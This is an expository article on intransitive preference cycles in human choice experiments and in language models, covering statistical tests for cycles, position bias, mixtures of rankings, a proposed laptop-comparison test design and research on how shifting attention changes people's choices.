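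To find people who might use the rule, Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary session. Eight of them took the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better chance in the most distant pair. In five weekly sessions, these eight answered each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier answers. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. One student took $5.00 over $4.50 in 70% of trials, $4.50 over $4.00 in 60%, and $4.00 over $5.00 in 85%. Another described following almost exactly the threshold rule. When asked, this student did not think the rule could lead to cycles but was not sure.

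The students were preselected, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how common cycles are. The preselection doesn't undermine the finding for any one student, because the main sessions collected new answers. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles. Only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in payoff were smaller.

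In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants using bar charts of their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The instructions said that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is a good reason to disregard small differences. Tversky estimated a threshold for each of the 15 students who mostly followed the threshold pattern in a preliminary session, and constructed new applicants to match. About two weeks later, 31% of the triples in these students' choices formed cycles. The threshold rule predicted 30%, while a model in which majority choices never cycle predicted 20%. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and one who saw the record said it must have been a mistake.

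### When adding up differences gives a ranking

Like majority rule, the threshold rule is an extreme case of a broader model. In that model, the chooser converts the difference on each attribute into an advantage or disadvantage, not necessarily in proportion to its size, and adds up the results.

Tversky proved exactly when such a chooser has a consistent ranking of all possible options. With one attribute, there is always a ranking. With two, the conversion must be the same for both, apart from a change of unit. With three or more, every conversion must multiply the difference by a fixed number to get the advantage. The model is then the same as giving each option a total score and comparing the totals.

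Counting wins does not weigh differences in proportion to their size, so it can produce cycles with three attributes. It cannot produce them with two equally weighted attributes, because it treats both in the same way. The threshold rule can produce cycles with two attributes because it applies a threshold to probability but not to payoff. Strictly, the theorem covers continuous conversions of differences into preferences, and both rules are limiting cases of these. The theorem implies only that some set of options will produce a cycle, so an experimenter who picks options without a theory may well find none.

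The layout may matter too. Tversky argued that people are more likely to score each option as a whole when they see one option at a time, and to compare differences when they see one attribute at a time.

### Changing rankings instead of cycles

Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined these data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. One problem was that the significance test originally used on these data relied on a distribution that does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie at the edge of what the hypothesis allows, such as exactly one half. After Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one of the eight students still significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

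The larger objection was that a majority cycle is not enough to show cyclic preferences, since a person whose ranking changes from day to day can also produce one. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students violated it in at least one triple, but only one did so clearly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

For example, the student with choice rates of 70%, 60% and 85% has a total of 2.15, which is over the limit of 2. But with 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the total is about 0.17, so an excess of 0.15 could easily be chance. This student exceeded the limit in six triples, and the p-value for all of them together was still 0.34.

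The same answers are much stronger evidence against a single noisy scale. Their log-odds sum is 2.99, with a standard error of about 0.9, which is more than three standard errors above the zero that the Bradley-Terry model requires. Passing the triangle test therefore doesn't show that a person applies one ranking with errors, because someone who switches between rankings would pass too.

The mixture may still be implausible, because to come close to this student's figures, a person would have to rank the $4.00 gamble first, $5.00 second and $4.50 last nearly half of the time. Ranking the gambles by payoff or by probability does not produce that order. The triangle test does not account for this, because it allows every ranking equally.

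Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. The students answered each pair 20 times in three sets of gambles: the original set with payoffs adjusted for inflation, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. One student significantly exceeded the triangle limit in both cash sets. These were the only two significant results in 54 tests, and chance alone would give up to about three.

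A test can also miss real violations. The researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that broke the limit, and their test detected 77% of the violations. It would detect a mild cycle less often, because many of the random sets broke the limit by a wide margin.

Another 107 data sets contained only pooled answers from many people. Four of these significantly exceeded the limit, again no more than expected by chance. But pooled data are poor evidence either way, because pooling can create a cycle that no single person has (Condorcet's paradox), and cycles in opposite directions can cancel out.

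### Repeating the questions and changing the display

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, looked for people who gave the same cycle twice. They offered the 1969 gambles to hundreds of people and asked about each pair twice, with the positions of the gambles swapped. The repeats let an analyst estimate error rates without assuming anything about transitivity, instead of picking whatever rates would explain a cycle away. In the error model that Birnbaum and Schmidt also use, an error rate of e gives a chance of 2e(1 − e) that the two answers differ, so a reversal rate of 32% would mean an error rate of 20%.

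In their first experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez showed the chances of winning as numbers. Of 417 students, 220 twice ranked the $4.00, $4.50 and $5.00 gambles by the chance of winning. Only five repeated the predicted cycle, and five repeated the opposite one. With prizes 100 times as large, one of 327 students repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite. After allowing for errors, the researchers estimated that about 5% of people in the small-prize version and 1% in the large-prize version really had cyclical preferences.

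The second experiment showed the chances as pie charts, and half of the participants also saw the percentages. Without percentages, the estimated share of participants with cyclical preferences was about 6%, both among students and among people recruited online. With percentages, it was between 1% and 2%. The gambles were identical, so the difference came from how easily people could read one attribute.

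That finding could be explained even if each person has a single overall value for every gamble. Someone who cannot see the difference between two similar slices may treat the chances as equal and prefer the larger prize. When the slices are clearly different, the same person combines chance and prize. The choices then form a cycle because of how the person perceives the chart, without any separate criteria.

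Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested this with two extra choices. In both, the risky gamble paid either $7.25 or $1.25, and the safe gamble paid either $4.25 or $3.25. The chance of the better prize was 5% for both gambles in one choice and 95% for both in the other. A person who compares one attribute at a time should ignore the chance, which is equal within each pair, and choose the same type of gamble both times. Most people chose the safe gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%. Among the 37 people who met the 1969 criterion for a likely cycle, 26 did so on both repeats, which suggests that they combined the attributes into an overall value.

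A prompt that makes small differences hard to read could create a cycle by itself, just as a prompt that leaves out information can. Intransitivity in the pie-chart condition was still well below the 1969 figures. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that the layout of the cards, which made the slices harder to compare, or the length of the original experiment might explain the remaining difference.

### Comparing models person by person

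A later analysis gives some support to the view that the cycles are real. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, combined the 1969 gamble data with data from four replications, 116 people in all, and tested which model best described each person. They had no data for 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out after a preliminary session.

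Their main model has two parameters: the starting level of the log-odds of taking the higher payoff, and the fixed amount by which those log-odds fall with each step between the gambles in the table. For the student with rates of 70%, 60% and 85%, the best-fitting log-odds are 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps). This gives a probability of 0.82 for neighbouring gambles, 0.64 for gambles two steps apart, 0.40 for three and 0.20 for four. The preference reverses between two and three steps, which produces the cycle. In this model the person weighs the differences in both payoff and probability in every choice, but the difference in probability gains importance faster as the gambles move apart. The rival model has one fixed probability of taking the higher payoff below a threshold and another above it.

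Ranyard and colleagues found that models with a majority cycle gave the best fit for 34 people, almost 30% of the total, and models that break the triangle inequality did so for about 16%. A Bayesian comparison, which also penalises flexible models, raised these shares to 35% and about 23%. Where the analysis could separate weighing differences from the threshold rule, weighing differences nearly always fit better (23 people against two in the first comparison). Using more accurate methods, they also found that three of the eight original students, rather than one, violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly.

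The most persuasive part of the analysis comes from four data sets in which Ranyard and colleagues used a person's choices in one session or set of gambles to predict whether that person would cycle in another. About two thirds of the 29 people they expected to cycle did so, compared with roughly 15% of the other 31. Random error would not carry over in this way from one set of answers to the next.

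These gambles have only two attributes, so the cycles cannot come from a majority vote. They fit better with the shifting-weights account.

### Candidates with equal averages

In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) used options built like the three laptops. Participants saw a sequence of paired bars showing the scores of two job candidates, then tried to choose the candidate with the higher average. Accurate answers could earn a bonus.

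In experiment 1, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars per choice, each pair for 0.4 seconds. Some trials used three candidates, A, B and C, with the same nine scores in different orders, so their averages were equal. But A had the higher bar against B in six of the nine pairs, as did B against C, and C against A. People chose the candidate that had the higher bar more often 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three comparisons. Tested individually, 17 of the 28 people showed this tendency to a statistically significant degree.

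Tsetsos and colleagues propose selective integration as the explanation. On each attribute, the chooser counts the higher score in full and multiplies the lower score by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, then adds up each option's scores. When w is 0.5 and the chooser compares laptops A and B, A wins on battery and speed, so its total is 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5. B wins only on price, so its total is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. The same calculation for the other two pairs completes the forward cycle. If w is 0, the totals tie at 6.

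Selective integration lies between adding up points and counting wins. Two results from the experiment favor it over pure counting. When the researchers raised all of one candidate's bars by the same small amount, people chose that candidate more often, although this did not change the balance of wins. People were also more accurate when the better candidate had the more variable scores. Selective integration predicts this because a variable candidate's high scores tend to win and count in full, while its low scores tend to lose and are discounted.

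The two rules would give different results for the laptops if the differences in battery life doubled. With battery scores of 4, 2 and 0, and w = 0.5, A beats C by 5.5 to 5, but a buyer who counts wins would still choose C.

Discounting may also help people choose well. It tends to widen the gap between the two totals, which makes the final comparison less sensitive to late noise, the noise that enters while the totals build up. In simulations with a lot of late noise, some discounting gave more correct answers than none. In all four experiments, Tsetsos and colleagues estimated stronger discounting in people with more late noise. If so, noise may be the reason someone uses a rule that produces cycles, as well as an alternative explanation for a cycle.

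Experiment 1 could not establish cycles within individuals, because each person saw each pair of candidates only once. In Experiment 4, 21 people each judged the same three candidates repeatedly on intelligence, motivation and experience. Eleven of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, when about one would be expected to by chance. Only three violated the triangle inequality.

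Tsetsos and colleagues consider the triangle test unsuitable here because noise can hide a real cycle. As the last section showed, a sufficiently noisy vote stays within the triangle limit. With equal weights and b = 1.5, for example, each of the three probabilities is 0.62, similar to those of the average participant in experiment 1.

Davis-Stober and colleagues (2016) objected, in *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*, that pooling choices could have created the effect. The participants would then resemble the dissertation advisor. The design of experiment 4 allows this, because the three attributes appeared in random order and later bars influenced people more than earlier ones. Someone who judged only by the last attribute would switch among three rankings and choose each frequent winner two thirds of the time.

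In reply, Tsetsos and colleagues maintained that the violations were real, as they had in the original paper. The best evidence for this is the three people who broke the triangle limit, since no mixture of rankings predicts their choices. That evidence is modest, because if the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, three or more of 21 people would fail it by chance in about one in twelve experiments. The other violations could come from noisy voting, selective integration or turn-taking.

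Grouping the trials by which attribute came last would help distinguish a person who judges by that attribute alone from a voter, who picks the option favored by attributes with most of the total weight. Within each group, the first person's choices would follow the last attribute's ranking. The voter's choices would still form a cycle, provided that the last attribute had less than half of the weight.

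### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani use the speed of each choice as additional evidence. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so response times provide information about how strong a preference is, beyond what choice rates provide.

Suppose a person compares laptops A and B on one attribute at a time. Two times in three A is ahead by one point, and one time in three B is ahead by two. The person usually chooses A, but the average difference is zero. Choices of B should be faster, because they rest on a larger difference. The method therefore infers a preference for A only if the person has chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit. If so, the average difference favours A or is zero, whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as speed depends only on the size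 of the difference.

A cycle of three such preferences cannot come from a single overall value with noise added. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two datasets and attributed 19% of the cycles in one and 14% in the other to truly nontransitive preferences.

A convincing cycle therefore has to come from one chooser who answers the same pairs many times under the same conditions. Even then, pooling is a risk, as experiment 4 shows, and the same is true of answers from a language model. The analyst also needs to predict the direction of the cycle before collecting the answers. Five options contain ten triples and twenty possible cycles, so a search through all of them will often find a cycle by chance. For the three laptops, voting predicts only the forward cycle.

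## Establishing that a language model has a cycle to explain

An analyst first has to show that the model has a cycle, because changing the emphasis can't remove a cycle from a model that already ranks the three laptops consistently. If the model seems to cycle only because it favours whichever laptop comes first in the prompt, a new wording may break the pattern for reasons unrelated to criteria. Studies of language models report cycles in anywhere from almost no cases to about 15%, and much of the difference comes from the options and how the model is asked.

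### How often models cycle

The best-known claim that language models are coherent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and counted the cycles in random triples of outcomes. The chance of a cycle fell sharply with model size, to below 1% for the largest models. Thurstone's single-scale model also predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

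Random triples are a lenient test for cycles. Most triples from the list of 510 outcomes will include options of very different value, and even a chooser with conflicting criteria is likely to choose consistently among them. Tversky instead spaced his gambles to produce cycles.

Choices between investments are similarly orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Each model's score was the share of cases in which it chose A over C, given that it chose A over B and B over C. Random choices would score 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But the portfolios had only two attributes, so a weighted vote could not have produced a cycle.

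Cycles are more common when models judge written answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models which of two long answers to a question was better, taking the majority of three runs. Cycles appeared in 4.7% of the testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Long answers can differ in completeness, coherence, length and much else, so criteria have more room to conflict. The order of the answers may also have contributed. Swapping them lowered agreement with human preferences by about two percentage points for Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4, the two models with more cycles, but hardly changed it for GPT-4o.

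*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of gambles, three of them from Tversky's experiments. In each of six number formats, each model chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were against a model in which choices come from a mixture of rankings, and one was against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved chat or instruct models, including seven that involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format that showed prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages.

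These results don't show that the other models had stable preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always chose whichever gamble came first would have split every pair 10–10 and passed both tests.

### Value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenges the claim of coherence using some of the same outcomes as Mazeika and colleagues. Ajayi and colleagues turned each of 100 outcomes into a ladder of seven versions by strengthening or weakening one property. For example, one ladder runs from a person feeling faintly content for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

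The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose the ladder option at least as often after each step up. On average, models did so for only 59.5% of the ladder-alternative pairs, with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab, where the study originated, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between human happiness and saving an alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose happiness at two of the six steps up.

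The remaining 40.5% counts violations of the rule, which can occur without a cycle. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 in the chance of choosing the ladder option breaks the rule, but a cycle requires the chance to fall from above one half to below it. The score also depends on the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output and which the researchers set to 0. At that setting a model nearly always gives its highest-scoring answer, so ten trials in one order provide little more information than one. If a model chooses by position in one comparison but not in the next, its measured chance of choosing the ladder option can then move from 0.5 to 1, or back.

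GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, 10.1%, but the researchers calculated its results from token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly. Even a tiny dip therefore counted as a failure. A steadily rising curve fitted this model's results better than those of every other model except one.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the failures because they are concentrated in topics such as religion and personal freedom. But noise affects choices most when options are close in value, so it could produce the same pattern if the options in those topics were closer in value than the others.

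The multiple-evaluator account would also be a poor explanation for a cycle from a ladder. If laptop A gets a longer battery life and nothing else changes, it still beats B on every attribute where it did before. Voting, turn-taking and a single scale all predict that the model will choose A at least as often as before. If the model chooses A less often, that suggests the new wording changed the weights on the attributes, or that the model read the description differently.

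Reasoning before answering also raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. An analyst should therefore measure the baseline with the same reasoning setting as the later prompts.

### Cycles that come from position

The order in which the options are listed can create a perfect cycle by itself. Suppose a model has no preference among the laptops and always picks the first one listed. If the three prompts list A before B, B before C and C before A, the model chooses A, B and C in turn, which is the forward cycle. If the third prompt lists A before C instead, the model's choices produce the ranking A, B, C.

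Real models come close to this when the options are equally good. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a control with two identical portfolios, in which nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. The effect is harmless there because either answer leads to the same portfolio. It matters for the laptops because they are deliberately close in overall value in a test of cycles.

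Asking each question in both orders and averaging the log-odds corrects for position bias. Suppose the model's preference for A over B adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing A, and being listed first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing either option. The log-odds of choosing A are then 3 when A comes first and −1 when B does, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27. The average of the two log-odds is 1, the same as the preference alone.

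Averaging the probabilities gives 0.61, or log-odds of only 0.45. If the other two pairs behave the same way, averaging would shrink the log-odds sum from 3 to 1.35. Merging the answers from both orders prevents a false cycle but can make a real one look much weaker.

### Testing one noisy ranking against several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the noise account on seven open-weight language models, using four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

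The researchers ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far the choices within each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 data sets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. This chance rose with the gap in whatever way best fitted the real choices, so the result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

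The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. The difference remained significant when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts cannot fully explain it. But its size varied widely. For the runaway car, the typical difference ranged from 0.026 to 0.092 on the probability scale, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but negligible.

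This is strong evidence against a single scale with the same noise for every item. It doesn't rule out He and Natenzon's models, in which some pairs are harder to compare than others. Not every shortfall indicates a cycle, but some of the triples contain one. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

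The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, in which each answer is a noisy choice based on one ranking, drawn at random with fixed weights. In most cases, the mixture predicted answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. They summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For the runaway car, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures are unreliable as counts, because the method recovered simulated mixtures less well when they contained five rankings.

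Mixtures also appeared on factual questions, where no values compete. Four of the seven models had an effective number of about 2 or more for city populations, and four did for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its fitted rankings (with weights of 29% and 12%) but 41st in the main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. A model's answers can therefore fit several rankings because its knowledge is inconsistent, not because it applies separate criteria.

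They also acknowledge that the fitted rankings lack independent validation. Validation is needed because the fit uses only how often each item wins in each pair, and different mixtures of rankings can produce the same win rates. For example, an equal mix of the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A gives each item an even chance in every pair. So does an equal mix of B, A, C and C, A, B, or flipping a coin for each choice.

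### Moral choices in two presentation orders

*Do large language models rank moral values?* examines five models: Llama 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model had to choose which of two one-sentence stories was morally worse. The stories illustrated violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one story, a runner violates fairness by taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

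The researchers grouped the stories into six blocks by severity, with one story per principle in each block, and presented every pair in both orders. This produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model's output, before it generated any text, so the probabilities had no sampling error.

| Pattern | Sets that fit |
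|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

The choices in the first row are more consistent than they may seem. Seven options allow 2,097,152 patterns of choice, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) are consistent rankings, so coin flips would almost never produce one. Of the 60 sets, 24 (40%) contain a cycle, but only 39 of the 2,100 triples in those 60 sets (about 2%) are cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips.

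Most of this structure depended on position. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the cycles. For one block, Llama 4 ranked the sanctity violation as the worst and the loyalty violation as the least bad, but reversing the order swapped those two rankings. A model that chose by position alone could produce such a reversal, so transitive choices in one order are weak evidence of a preference.

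A few cycles appeared in both orders, so position cannot explain them. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced the same one. They judged interrupting a mayor's speech worse than insulting a woman's looks, the insult worse than a former general's vow never to buy American products, and the vow worse than the interruption. This cycle would be a reasonable starting point for further tests, although such stories have no separate attributes that a prompt could easily emphasise one at a time.

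Averaging each model's 12 sets made the models look far more orderly, with the results for four of the five fitting both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. This can happen because sets that depart from a mixture in different directions can cancel out when averaged. The reverse is impossible, since the average of sets that all fit a mixture must also fit one. For the laptops, suppose one wording gives a probability of 0.9 for each choice in the forward cycle and another gives 0.1. Each wording produces a strong cycle, but the average is 0.5 in every pair.

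Pooling results across wordings can also create a majority cycle that no single wording produces, as can happen when pooling votes across people. Suppose one wording gives probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C, which follow the ranking A, B, C. Another wording gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs, which follow the ranking B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority choices form the forward cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. An analyst therefore has to look for the cycle within each wording before combining any results.

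### Why the evidence on mixtures seems to conflict

A mixture of rankings predicted sampled answers well in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, but 47 of the 60 sets of moral choices fitted no mixture. Much of this apparent disagreement about the turn-taking account arises because the first result tests whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking, while the second tests whether a mixture can match the probabilities exactly.

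A mixture can predict a chooser's choices much better than a single scale does and still fail an exact test. In the voting version with equal weights and b = 3, each choice in the forward cycle has a probability of 0.73. The best-fitting single scale predicts 0.50 for each pair, an error of 0.23, while the best-fitting mixture predicts 0.67, an error of 0.06. The exact test rejects every mixture because the voting probabilities violate the triangle inequality.

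An exact test can also reject a mixture when there is no cycle. A model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only 95% of the time, slightly exceeds the triangle limit. Some of GPT-5.2's sets likewise had a firm ranking that no mixture could fit. Failing the mixture test is therefore evidence of a vote only if the majority choices or the log-odds sum also indicate a cycle.

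The data also differed. The fitted mixtures came from answers pooled across wordings and orders, and pooling made most of the moral data fit a mixture too, so some of the fitted rankings may reflect different prompts rather than criteria that change between runs of the same prompt. Several of the models with fitted mixtures also reasoned before answering, while the probabilities for the moral choices came from models with reasoning switched off. If different considerations come up in different runs of reasoning, the answers will look as if the criteria change between runs.

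Finally, the two sets of experiments had no model in common. Running both analyses on the same model with the same prompts would show how much of the conflict remains.

### Collecting a baseline

For the laptops, the scores first need to become facts that a prompt can state. One possible set is:

| Laptop | Battery life | Price | Speed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 hours | $1,100 | 80 |
| B | 10 hours | $900 | 70 |
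| C | 8 hours | $1,000 | 90 |

The model should make each choice in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Each prompt should show only two laptops, because in the portfolio experiments, adding a clearly worse third option changed the odds between the original two in every model.

The letters A, B and C suggest an order, so the prompts should label the laptops with letters drawn at random. Labels may matter less than position, since random labels made no meaningful difference to the portfolio choices, but randomising them has no downside. The prompts should also rotate the order of the attributes, because a baseline that always lists battery life first may already emphasise it.

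Three pairs, two orders, three rotations of the attributes and four wordings make 72 prompts. The wordings should differ in ways irrelevant to the choice, such as using "select" instead of "choose". Number formats should vary too, because many of the violations in the Llama experiments came from one format.

Where the provider reveals token probabilities, the analyst should read those of the two labels directly. The labels should account for nearly all of the probability. They did in the moral experiments, with averages of at least 98%, but in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, or if the model reasons before answering, the analyst has to sample complete answers many times, because a probability read before the reasoning is a poor guide to the final answer.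 A temperature of 1 is better than 0 for sampling, because at 0 preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 both look nearly certain.

Two control questions help interpret the answers. The first is a choice between identical laptops, which measures how much position and labels affect the model's choices. The second is a choice between two laptops, one of which is better on every attribute, which shows whether the model reads the descriptions correctly. All twelve models in the portfolio experiments passed a check similar to the second, so a failure would suggest a fault in the prompt.

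The attribute values may need adjusting, since a voting cycle requires every attribute to have less than half of the weight. Suppose price has a weight of 0.55 and the other two attributes split the rest equally. With b = 3, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.43, 0.84 and 0.84. A forward cycle requires all three to be above 0.5, and only the first is not. In that pair, price favors B while the other two attributes favor A, so price has too much weight.

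The analyst can then narrow the range of prices, for example to $950, $1,000 and $1,050. This will help if the model's choices depend on the size of the price difference. If they depend only on which laptop is cheaper, narrowing the range will change nothing until the difference is too small to influence them, and it is better to replace price with a less important attribute.

Adjusting the values to balance the attributes can produce cycles by chance. If the model compares the laptops on a single noisy scale, this adjustment also makes them nearly equal in value, which is when chance cycles are most common. An analyst who keeps changing the values until a cycle appears will eventually find one, so the answers used for tuning cannot count as evidence. Once the values are fixed, the model has to produce the cycle again in new answers, just as Tversky selected students in one session and tested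 them in others.

A second trio of laptops is a further check. If laptops D, E and F have scores of (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2), voting with balanced weights predicts D over E, E over F and F over D. A model that cycles only in the original trio may be reacting to something specific to those descriptions.

### When to go on

The baseline justifies continuing if, with the log-odds averaged over the two orders, the new answers show the forward cycle under nearly every wording and the log-odds sum is clearly above zero. Probabilities of roughly 0.6 to 0.85 in each pair are convenient because emphasis can then shift a choice in either direction. If they are all close to 1, even a large change in the weights may be hard to see.

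A model with one dominant attribute can also qualify, if the later prompts are meant to create a cycle rather than remove one. In the example with price at 0.55, the majority choices follow the ranking B, C, A, but the log-odds are −0.3, 1.65 and 1.65, which still add up to 3.

If the log-odds sum is near zero, the model either ranks the laptops or has no preference among them, and there is no cycle to explain. A clearly negative sum means the choices lean towards the backward cycle, as in salience theory, so the later prompts would need different predictions. If the cycle appears in only one order or under only one wording, the prompt is the likely cause, and the analyst should correct it before emphasising any attribute.

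## How shifting people's attention changes their choices

The predictions for the three laptops assume that making battery life stand out raises its weight. Research on people mostly supports this, but the effect varies widely in size and is sometimes too small to change their choices. Some of these studies also show that how options are displayed can create a cycle as well as remove one.

### Telling people what to consider

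Caltech's *Think Healthy, Eat Healthy* describes a 2011 experiment in which Todd Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Antonio Rangel tested whether reminders to think about health would change what people agreed to eat. In a brain scanner, 33 volunteers who were not dieting looked at 180 foods, from candy bars to broccoli, and said whether they would eat each one after the session. Before every ten foods, the researchers told them to consider healthiness, consider taste or decide naturally. At the end, the researchers picked one food at random and served it to anyone who had agreed to eat it.

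The volunteers said yes to 50% of the foods when deciding naturally and to 34% after the health reminder. They turned down more of the unhealthy foods, including the tasty ones, and accepted more foods that were healthy but not tasty. The taste reminder made no real difference to what they accepted, probably because taste already influenced their choices so strongly. Emphasising an attribute that already dominates may therefore have no effect, even if emphasising other attributes does.

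Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, asked 36 people to choose between each of a series of foods and a fixed alternative. People made the healthier choice 44% of the time when responding naturally, 79% when told to focus on health and 42% when told to focus on taste. Tusche and Hutcherson then fitted a model in which a food's value is a weighted sum of its healthiness and tastiness, and estimated the weights.

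| Instruction | Weight of healthiness | Weight of tastiness |
|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | −0.0003 | 0.0163 |
| Focus on health | 0.0121 | 0.0044 |
| Focus on taste | −0.0019 | 0.0167 |

Only the relative sizes of the weights are meaningful here. The health instruction raised healthiness from almost none of the total weight to nearly three quarters of it. Taste lost about as much weight as healthiness gained, so the total hardly changed, consistent with the assumption behind the laptop predictions.

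That assumption failed in another task, in which 49 people accepted or rejected proposals for dividing money with a stranger. An instruction to focus on ethics raised the weight of fairness from 0.0018 to 0.0062 and the weight of the stranger's payoff from 0.0010 to 0.0047. The weight of the person's own payoff fell only from 0.0082 to 0.0070, so the total weight rose by more than half. Emphasizing one attribute can evidently also raise the weight of related ones, and under voting a larger total weight would also increase the log-odds sum.

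It is hard to say how much of this change comes from attention. Someone told to focus on healthiness "when making the choice" may hear a request to choose the healthy food. Hare and colleagues reduced this problem by telling their volunteers always to choose what they preferred. Tusche and Hutcherson found no significant link between people's stated motivation to follow the instructions and the change in their choices, but with so few people they could have missed a moderate link.

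Neither experiment is evidence for separate criteria. A weighted sum with new weights describes people's choices after the instruction well, and it still puts every option on a single scale. Tusche and Hutcherson found that the instructions changed how the brain represented particular attributes but not how it represented the combined value. This is also consistent with a single overall value, because a chooser who has one must still work out the attributes before adding them up.

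### Where people look

A gentler way to shift attention is to change where people look. The usual theory of how looking affects choice is the attentional drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up over time until it reaches a threshold. Whatever the person is not looking at counts for less. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* gives the equations for two options. If the options are laptops A and B, with values vA and vB, the evidence x changes at each moment by:

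- d(vA − θvB) + noise, while the person looks at A
- d(θvA − vB) + noise, while the person looks at B

The person chooses A if x reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. The number d sets how fast x moves, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the unattended laptop's value that still counts. If both laptops are worth 2 and θ is 0.6, looking at A still moves x towards +1 by 0.8d on average. Emphasis on an attribute therefore has to apply to both laptops equally, because highlighting only A's battery life could favour A just by drawing attention to A.

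*Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* adds a discount for attributes, η, which reduces the contribution of any attribute the person is not looking at. Let a1, a2 and a3 be A's scores on battery, price and speed, and b1, b2 and b3 be B's. While the person looks at A's battery life, the two discounts together change the evidence by

d{[w1a1 + η(w2a2 + w3a3)] − θ[w1b1 + η(w2b2 + w3b3)]} + noise.

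When the person's gaze moves to A's price, price counts in full and battery takes the discount.

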